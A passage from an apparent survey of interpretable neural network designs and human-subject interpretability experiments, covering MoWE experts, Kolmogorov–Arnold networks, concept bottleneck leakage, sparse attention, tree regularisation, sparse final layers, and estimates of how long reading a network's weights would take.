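The experts in an ordinary mixture have separate weights but add their outputs to the same residual channels. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) gives each expert its own channel. The design, MoWE, has 768 channels and 768 experts in each layer. Each expert reads all the channels, passes them through eight hidden units and writes one number to its own channel. The router selects 38 experts for each token, so the other channels receive nothing from that layer's experts.

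A small artificial task distinguishes the effect of routing from that of separate channels. Each example had one of 32 hidden causes, which the network had to infer from noisy data to predict other data. An ordinary mixture of experts and MoWE predicted equally well, and their routers were about equally good at sorting the examples by cause. But MoWE concentrated each cause in fewer channels. Routers can therefore divide up the work without making that division readable in the output.

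The researchers then trained 19-layer language models, with two runs of each design. To measure readability in one model of each kind, a language model described each channel from 20 passages where it was strongly active, then scored how well the description fitted 20 new ones. A vague description such as "technical text" might fit almost any channel, so the team also scored descriptions borrowed from other channels, and computed:

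specificity = (own fit − borrowed fit) / (1 − borrowed fit)

| Design | Loss on held-out text | Own fit | Borrowed fit | Specificity | Specificity after a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Ordinary mixture | 2.220 | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 | 0.289 |
| MoWE | 2.417 | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 | 0.384 |

The ordinary mixture has the best-fitting descriptions, but they fit other channels almost as well. MoWE's advantage comes almost entirely from descriptions that don't fit other channels. The rotation, which replaces each channel with a random combination of all of them, lowers MoWE's score but leaves the dense model's unchanged. The dense model's own channels are therefore no easier to read than random combinations of them.

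That result is unsurprising, because nothing in an ordinary transformer ties features to single residual channels. Its MLP neurons are more likely to line up with features, because the activation function acts on each one separately. The low score for the ordinary mixture doesn't contradict Herbst and his colleagues, who tested neurons inside the experts rather than the channels the experts write to. A fairer comparison for MoWE is a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model's MLP output. Its features scored 0.489, which is statistically indistinguishable from MoWE's 0.523.

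MoWE used about as much computation per token as the dense model and predicted slightly better, but stored 2.6 times as many parameters. The ordinary mixture predicted much better than both, with 3.3% more computation and a third more parameters than MoWE. Someone who chose MoWE over an ordinary mixture for its readable channels would therefore get substantially worse predictions.

The separation also lasts only until the experts' outputs join the residual stream, after which attention and later layers can mix the channels again. A channel with a clear label may still depend on all 768 inputs. Mankash and colleagues traced how MoWE completes "A right angle is 90" with "degrees". They found four channels, in layers 3, 7, 8 and 13, with labels such as "measurement numbers", and each affected the next more than most alternatives did. Switching off all four lowered the score for "degrees" far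 more than switching off random channels from the same layers. But 722 channel-and-layer pairs were active on that token, and without these four the probability of "degrees" fell only from 71.5% to 67.0%.

In a second case study, the team trained a classifier on each model's channels to recognise requests for help with making explosives. The MoWE classifier used 15 channels and was right on 95.5% of test requests. The dense model's classifier used 28 and was right on 92.5%, so useful detection didn't require channels that people could label. On all 100 dangerous requests, adding a stored pattern to seven MoWE channels changed the next word to one that could begin a refusal, while the equivalent change to the dense model had no effect. The researchers checked only that word, not the rest of the answer.

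The teams that designed Monet and MoWE ran all of these tests themselves, whereas the studies by Herbst and Ye examined models that other organisations had built for efficiency. MoWE's readability scores also depend on a language model's judgement, and its designers list broader evaluation by people among the next steps.

### Learned curves on the connections

In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), each connection applies its own learned curve to its input instead of multiplying the input by a weight, and each neuron only adds the results. Ziming Liu and Max Tegmark, who had earlier worked on brain-inspired modular training, introduced the design with others in *KAN* (2024).

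A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) needs only three curves to compute e^(sin(πx) + y²). One connection turns x into sin(πx), another turns y into y², a neuron adds them, and a third connection applies the exponential. Each curve depends on one variable, so a person can plot it.

Training usually starts with more connections than the task needs, so the loss includes two penalties. The first is an L1 penalty on the average size of each connection's output. The second is the entropy of those sizes within a layer:

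entropy = −sum over all connections of p × log p

Here p is a connection's share of the layer's total. Two connections with sizes of 1 and 1 have the same L1 penalty as two with sizes of 1.9 and 0.1, but their entropies are 0.69 and 0.20. The entropy penalty therefore favours concentrating the signal in a few connections. After training, the user removes the weak ones and compares each remaining curve with a list of known functions, such as sine, square and exponential. Each candidate can be shifted and stretched to fit:

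curve ≈ c × f(ax + b) + d

Replacing the curves with the best matches turns the network into a formula, and further training adjusts the constants.

A simple calculation may still be hard to recognise in the formula. KANs can add but have no operation for multiplying two variables, so a network that has to compute xy may compute it as ½[(x + y)² − x² − y²]. Every curve in this network is a recognisable straight line or parabola, but the reader has to do some algebra to see the product. A deep KAN can also compose so many curves that no one can follow the combination, even if each plot is clear. And several functions may match a curve equally well over the range of the data but differ outside it.

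A curve also takes more parameters than a weight. If each curve has 13, a layer with 100 connections needs 1,300 parameters instead of 100, so comparing networks of the same shape gives the KAN an advantage. Yu, Yu and Wang, in *KAN or MLP* (2024), compared the two designs with equal numbers of parameters or equal computation. Ordinary networks generally did better on machine learning, vision, language and audio tasks, and KANs did better only at representing formulas. Ordinary networks matched or beat KANs on formulas too when they used the same kind of learnable curve as their activation function. The KANs' advantage on formulas therefore seems to come from the curves rather than from their placement on the connections. Readability is the main reason to accept a KAN's lower accuracy on other tasks, but the study did not compare how easily people could read the two kinds of network.

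### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model uses features that people name before training, whereas all the previous designs leave training to choose the features and a person to label them afterwards. Its first part predicts named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's breast or the shape of its beak, and its second part predicts the bird's species from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested the design on photographs of birds and X-rays of knees in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Its accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary networks, and correcting the predicted concepts by hand improved its answers. But the training images need labels for every concept as well as for the final answer.

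A concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named after. Suppose two species both have red breasts, and no concept on the list distinguishes them. If both parts of the network train together, the first part could output 0.95 for "red breast" when it sees one species and 0.85 when it sees the other. The second part can then tell them apart by checking whether the score is above 0.9. To a person, both scores mean that the breast is probably red. If someone sees that the breast is red and corrects 0.85 to 1, the model switches from the right species to the wrong one.

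This extra information is called leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that concept scores contained information beyond the named concepts, and that obvious remedies did not fully prevent this. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would stop the leakage in the example, but the model could then no longer tell the two species apart. A short list of concepts is easy to read but makes leakage more likely, and a complete list may be too long to label or follow.

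### Sparse attention

Attention weights look like a ready-made explanation because they show how much a head takes from each token. Ordinary attention uses a softmax, which never gives a token a weight of exactly zero. Sparse alternatives such as sparsemax subtract a common threshold from the scores and set negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the rest add up to 1. For scores of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5, softmax gives 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12, while sparsemax uses a threshold of 0.3 and gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0, so the third token seems to have played no part.

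But after the first layer, the representation at a token's position no longer contains information about that token alone. Earlier layers may have copied information about the third word to the first position, so a head that ignores the third position can still use the third word. Meister, Lazov and colleagues tested this on three text classification tasks in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021). They found only a weak relationship between each input word and the internal representation at its position, with or without sparse attention. They also found no other convincing way to use sparse attention weights to identify a small set of influential words. In their experiments, sparsity may even have made attention less plausible as an explanation.

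Later work on sparse post-training removed most attention connections from finished models and obtained much smaller circuits. This doesn't contradict the finding by Meister and her colleagues, because they tested whether the weights of a sparse attention layer show which words matter, while the later work traced connections through several layers. Such tracing can follow information from one word to another word's position. The smaller circuits leave fewer connections to trace, but finding out what each one carries still takes separate work.

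## Experiments with people: how much structure a person can follow

A correct circuit is of little use unless someone can follow it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model "simulatable" if a person can work through every step from the input and parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time, and "decomposable" if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Researchers still use these categories. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can still simulate them.

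A model can be decomposable without being simulatable. In a linear model that multiplies each of 10,000 measurements by a weight and adds the results, each weight has a clear meaning, but nobody can do 10,000 multiplications by hand in a reasonable time. Lipton therefore argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, since a large one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a single weight can be misread, because it depends on which other measurements the model includes. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system.

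Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human limits keep the uncertainty to a few orders of magnitude. Experiments can narrow that range by measuring what people can do with models of known size.

### Working out a model's answer by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out what answer a model would give. Each participant did this for a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and a tiny neural network, all with two to five inputs and a yes-or-no answer. For the regression and the network, the screen showed every multiplication and addition with a box for the result. Participants then had to say what the answer would be if one input changed slightly. They could see their earlier calculations but had no boxes for new ones.

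The researchers analysed answers from the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried their best. Someone who guessed would answer each question correctly half the time and both correctly a quarter of the time.

| Model | Right on the original input | Right after the change | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
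| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

On the original input, the small gap between the regression and the network could be due to chance. After the change, participants did better with the regression than with the network, where they scored 54%, which was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. So participants could carry out a network's arithmetic with some success and still not know how a small change to the input would affect its answer.

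Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each model performed. In their example tree, an input that reaches its answer after five questions takes 17 operations, and one that needs ten takes 32. People took longer when there were more operations. Accuracy clearly fell with the number of operations only for trees, perhaps because the regressions and networks covered a narrower range of sizes. Some participants spent more than 30 minutes on a network. The researchers suggest that people struggle beyond about 100 operations, but only the networks required that many, so the difficulty may come from the type of model rather than the number of operations.

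If tracing an edge takes at least one operation, the nine-edge circuit that closes a string in Gao and colleagues' model is well within this limit. Their average circuits, with several hundred to a few thousand edges, are beyond it. The comparison is rough, because a researcher can label the parts of a circuit without doing all its arithmetic. Scores from different experiments are also hard to compare. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no standard way to measure either of Lipton's properties. It uses multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and how the formula behaves as one variable changes.

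### Length, repetition and new concepts

Counting operations treats every step as equally hard. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested which kinds of complexity slow readers most. Participants read rules about which food or medicine suited an imaginary alien, so they could not rely on prior knowledge. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to control their structure. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer.

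Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people and analysed data from 367, excluding the others mainly because they failed the practice questions. They varied the number of lines, the length of each rule's conclusion, how often conditions recurred, and how many new concepts the rules contained. A new concept was a combination of conditions that appeared more than once. Some versions named the combination on a separate line and then used the name, while others wrote it out each time. The table shows the estimated extra time for people who answered correctly.

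| Change to the rules | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more term in each conclusion | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more appearance of each condition | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |
| One more new concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 13.0 s | 7.9 s |

One new concept slowed people down as much as five or six extra lines. The effects of new concepts and of naming them were statistically significant in both settings, but the effect of repetition was not significant in either. None of the changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed, so the difficulty probably showed up as extra time.

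A penalty on the number of weights therefore misses part of what makes a model hard to read, because it doesn't count the unfamiliar concepts that the weights connect. The result for naming is more surprising, since programmers usually make code easier to read by naming recurring parts. Lage and colleagues suggest that named concepts may have made the rules harder to scan. Each name also appeared only twice after its definition, so readers had little chance to benefit from learning it. A label for part of a neural network might be worth learning if the part recurs hundreds of times, but this experiment didn't test that.

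### Penalising the length of a decision path

A regulariser can aim to reduce the work a reader has to do. Lipton points out that the number of nodes in a decision tree may grow much faster than the number of steps from its first question to an answer. Someone checking a single decision needs to follow only one path. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *Beyond Sparsity*, which introduced tree regularisation for neural networks.

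Their method fits a decision tree that imitates the network's answers on a set of examples. It then counts the questions on each example's path through the tree and takes the average. Training minimises:

total loss = task loss + λ × average path length

The best tree changes in jumps as the weights change, so the path length has no useful gradient. Wu and colleagues train a second, small network to estimate the path length from the main network's weights, and refit it as training goes on. The estimate changes smoothly, so gradient descent can lower it.

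For example, two trees might have seven questions each. In a balanced tree, every example passes through three questions. In the other tree, the questions form a chain, and half of the examples that reach each question stop there. The average path in the chain is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/64, or about 1.98 questions. The penalty therefore favours the chain, even though 1 example in 64 needs all seven questions.

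Penalising path length can also give a very different result from penalising the number of weights. A network with ten hidden neurons and 110 weights can compute whether an even number of ten switches are on. A decision tree that does this exactly has to test all ten switches on every path, and needs 1,023 tests in total. A short tree could reproduce the outputs of a network with millions of nonzero weights if those outputs depend on only a few simple thresholds.

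The tree only imitates the network, so on some inputs a person who follows it may reach a different answer from the network's, or the same answer for a different reason. The questions also need to be about something people recognise, such as blood pressure. Even a short path of questions about single pixels would explain little. Slack and colleagues found that people's accuracy falls as they follow longer paths, which supports this kind of penalty. But people took longer when there were new concepts in Lage and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that the content of each question matters too.

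### Visible workings and missed mistakes

Someone who understands a model should also be better at noticing when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with a total of 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The researchers varied whether the model used two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and whether participants could see its weights or only its prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments, and on ordinary ones the two models made the same predictions after rounding, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

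In the first two experiments, people also guessed what the model would predict. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed best, as the researchers had expected. Those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model guessed worst, and did worse than people who saw no weights at all. Even eight visible weights could therefore make a model harder to predict. (The researchers had not planned this last comparison in advance, but the pattern appeared in both experiments.)

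The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms to test whether people caught mistakes. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom without adjusting for the odd combination, so they overpriced the apartment. People who could see the weights often corrected the price less than people who couldn't, although seeing the weights might have been expected to help them notice the mistake.

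| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Did people who saw the weights correct mistakes less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated the prices before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning; no clear difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The warning in experiment 4 fits this explanation, since it drew attention back to the unusual combination of rooms and removed the difference. In experiment 3, people had studied each apartment before any weights appeared.

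Visible weights did not help with ordinary apartments either. People followed the two-feature model with visible weights no more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden weights, although they would have made better estimates by accepting either model's predictions.

The participants were members of the public making quick estimates, whereas a researcher might spend a day on a circuit. The experimenters themselves benefited from seeing the weights. They designed the three-bathroom apartment because they could see how much the model added for each bathroom, and they note that such a case would have been harder to find in a hidden model. Gao and colleagues similarly used their bracket-counting circuit to construct inputs on which the model would fail. Visible workings may therefore help someone looking for a model's weaknesses but distract someone using its predictions.

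### A sparse final layer

The closest human test of weight sparsity in a neural network concerns only the last layer. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, took finished classifiers, kept the features they had learned, and trained a new final layer to combine those features into a decision. The penalty on the new layer's weights was an elastic net, which mixes L1 and L2:

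penalty = λ × [α × sum of |weights| + (1 − α)/2 × sum of squared weights]

The L1 part sets most of the weights to zero. In ResNet-50, the ordinary final layer uses 2,048 features for each ImageNet class. The sparse layer uses roughly 20 to 30, and accuracy falls from 74.0% to 72.2%.

Wong and colleagues then asked online workers to predict the model's choices. The workers saw pictures representing five features that the final layer used for a class, along with the weights on those features. They picked which of three photographs the model would consider most likely to belong to that class. The class was not named, so the workers could not succeed simply by recognising the object. Over 1,000 tasks for each model, they were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one. Guessing would give 33%.

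Another test suggests why the dense layer was so hard to predict. For each class, the researchers either kept only the ten features with the largest weights or removed those ten and kept the rest.

| Final layer | Accuracy with all features | With the ten largest only | With all the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

The sparse layer's decisions depend almost entirely on a few features, so a short list of them describes most of what it does. The dense layer's decisions depend on more features, and a list of its ten strongest leaves out so much that the remaining features work almost as well as the listed ones.

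The sparse layers also helped the researchers find faults. One language model labelled comments as toxic or harmless, and other researchers had already retrained it to reduce its bias against words for religions and other identities. With a sparse final layer, the model's visible features showed that it now treated such words as evidence that a comment was harmless. To check this, Wong and colleagues added the word "christianity" to toxic comments that the sparse version had labelled correctly. The sparse version then labelled 74% of them harmless and the dense version 62%, so both versions had the fault.

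People could also recognise why the model misclassified some images. Setting a single feature to zero corrected more than 30% of the sparse ImageNet model's errors. Workers judged that a picture of the responsible feature matched the misclassified image 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a random feature. The researchers did not report the same test for the dense layer.

These results are good evidence that a sparse final layer helps people predict a model's behaviour and find faults in it. But the layers below were as dense as before, and the workers saw pictures of what activated each feature without tracing how the network computed it. Understanding a network with sparse weights throughout would be much harder than what these workers did.

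### Predicting what activates a neuron

Individual units in an ordinary vision network are already hard to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested 767 units from nine networks on more than 1,900 people. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then had to say which of two new images would activate it more.

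In the easiest version, the two new images were the most and least activating ones available, and people were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers chose slightly less extreme images, from around the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy dropped sharply. In this harder version, participants who had seen synthetic images designed to activate the unit, instead of real photographs, did little better than guess. Units that were easy to predict in the easiest version were not reliably easy in the harder one. A person can therefore learn to recognise a unit's strongest examples without understanding how it usually behaves, a problem that Elhage and colleagues also suspected in their ratings of SoLU neurons.

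The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, but neither size nor the amount of training data made a practical difference to how well people could interpret them. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, one of the smallest and oldest. Zimmermann and colleagues also found no meaningful relationship between how sparsely a unit was active and how well people could predict its activity. This is evidence against assuming that a neuron is understandable because it rarely fires. The researchers did not set out to test networks trained for sparse activations, so such training could still help.

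The researchers estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's units in this way, about 7,000 of them, would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around $25,000. They released their data so that others could develop automatic substitutes, one of which is the score that von Rad and Seuffert applied to pruned networks. In von Rad and Seuffert's tests, the units in the final layer scored low, although each stands for a named class and should be among the easiest to predict. The score may therefore not always agree with human judgement.

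### The missing experiment

A limited search found no experiment since 2025 in which people tried to predict or correct a network trained to be modular, or one with sparse weights throughout. The researchers who developed such networks measured circuits and clusters, or described a few circuits themselves, but did not test whether other people understood these networks better than dense ones.

Such a test would need a sparse and a dense network that perform equally well. One group of participants could study the sparse network's circuit, another the dense network's circuit, and a third only examples of inputs and outputs. All three would then predict the networks' answers on new inputs, including some that the networks get wrong. The third group matters because people in the apartment experiments sometimes did better when they were not shown a model's workings. Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting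 task would be suitable, since sparse and dense models are known to make similar mistakes on it.

### How long it would take to read ten million weights

In the absence of such experiments, a simple calculation shows how far current reading methods are from covering a whole network. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of their three circuits, the simplest of which has nine edges. As an illustration, if a researcher could understand 10 edges a day and the time grew in proportion to the number of edges, a sparse model with 10 million nonzero weights would take a million days, or 4,000 person-years at 250 working days a year.

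The true figure could be higher. Gao and colleagues chose circuits that looked simple, and they had already used learned masks to locate the relevant parts. The effort might also grow faster than the number of edges, because a researcher has to understand how the edges work together.

The figure might be much lower for two reasons. One is that programs can write the descriptions. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim have used a language model to describe single weights, although at least 85% of the nonzero weights they tested in sparse models had no description that passed their strictest test. The other is that a network may use the same part many times, in which case the reading time would depend on the number of different parts instead of the number of weights. If every part occurred 100 times, only 100,000 of the 10 million connections would be distinct, and reading them would take 40 person-years.

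However, networks do not always reuse parts. Csordás and colleagues' network learned separate circuits for the same kind of addition, though one would have been enough. Such circuits may have different weights, so a person has to discover that they do the same thing before they can use one explanation for both. A regulariser that rewarded reuse might help more here than one that only removed weights.

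Automatic descriptions also need checking, because a fluent description can be wrong. At 10 a day, a person could check a random sample of 400 in 40 days and estimate the error rate to within about 5 percentage points. But if 1,000 of the 10 million descriptions hid a dangerous behaviour, the chance that the sample included any of them would be about 4%. Sampling can show that descriptions are usually right, which may be enough for a general account of the network. To find rare errors, researchers would need a way to choose which descriptions to check, or another automatic test they have good reason to trust.

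### When a more readable description is longer

Describing a network in terms of clearer parts can also increase the number of connections to read. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study from Anthropic, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They used a separate network, called a transcoder, to replace the MLP's neurons with 4,096 features, which are usually easier to label. They then calculated the direct effect of each token, position and feature on the others and on the model's output. These effects are called virtual weights because the model never stores them individually.

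The model has many more virtual weights than parameters because its channels act as a bottleneck. It has 4,096 possible tokens and 256 channels. One matrix takes the current token into the channels and another turns the channels into scores for the next token, and together they contain about 2.1 million parameters. But each of the 4,096 tokens has a direct effect on each of the 4,096 scores, which gives 16.8 million virtual weights. The whole model has 2.9 million parameters and about 331 million virtual weights.

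Many of these are side effects of passing so many connections through so few channels. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Someone who read only the largest weights would mistake this for something the model had learned. Turner and colleagues therefore measured how much each weight changes the model's predictions and, for a sample of weights, whether removing it raises or lowers the loss. They call a weight helpful if removing it raises the loss.

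Removing the virtual weights with the least effect shortened the description considerably, but it remained longer than the original model.

| What to keep | Share of virtual weights | Number | Compared with the original parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 331 million | 114 times |
| Enough to keep the rise in loss to about 0.01 nats | 30% | 99 million | 34 times |
| Enough to keep it to about 0.07 nats | 15% | 50 million | 17 times |
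| The most helpful, making up 99% of total helpfulness | 13.6% | 45 million | 16 times |
| The most helpful, making up 90% | 2.4% | 8 million | 2.8 times |

The last two rows are estimates from a sample of 7,765 weights, and they leave out the combined effect of removing many weights at once. Even the shortest version has more helpful virtual weights than the original model has parameters. At an illustrative rate of 10 a day, reading 8 million virtual weights would take 3,200 person-years, and the model has only one layer.

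In Lipton's terms, the virtual weights make the model more decomposable but less simulatable. A connection from "IN" to "E", which helps to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", means more to a reader than a number in a matrix shared by thousands of tokens. But there are far more such connections to follow. The easier description to use depends on the task, since someone investigating one prediction needs only the connections that affect it, while someone looking for unknown faults may need them all.

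Turner and colleagues leave open the possibility of a short, readable description. They suspect that the model would look sparser in a better set of features. For example, one connection between groups of tokens, such as those that end words and those that begin them, could replace thousands between individual tokens. The transcoder's features were also imperfect, and some still had several meanings. But the researchers doubt that a better way of choosing which virtual weights to remove would be enough without new features. Because they studied an ordinary dense model, their result doesn't show how many connections a reader would have to follow in a model trained with sparse weights.
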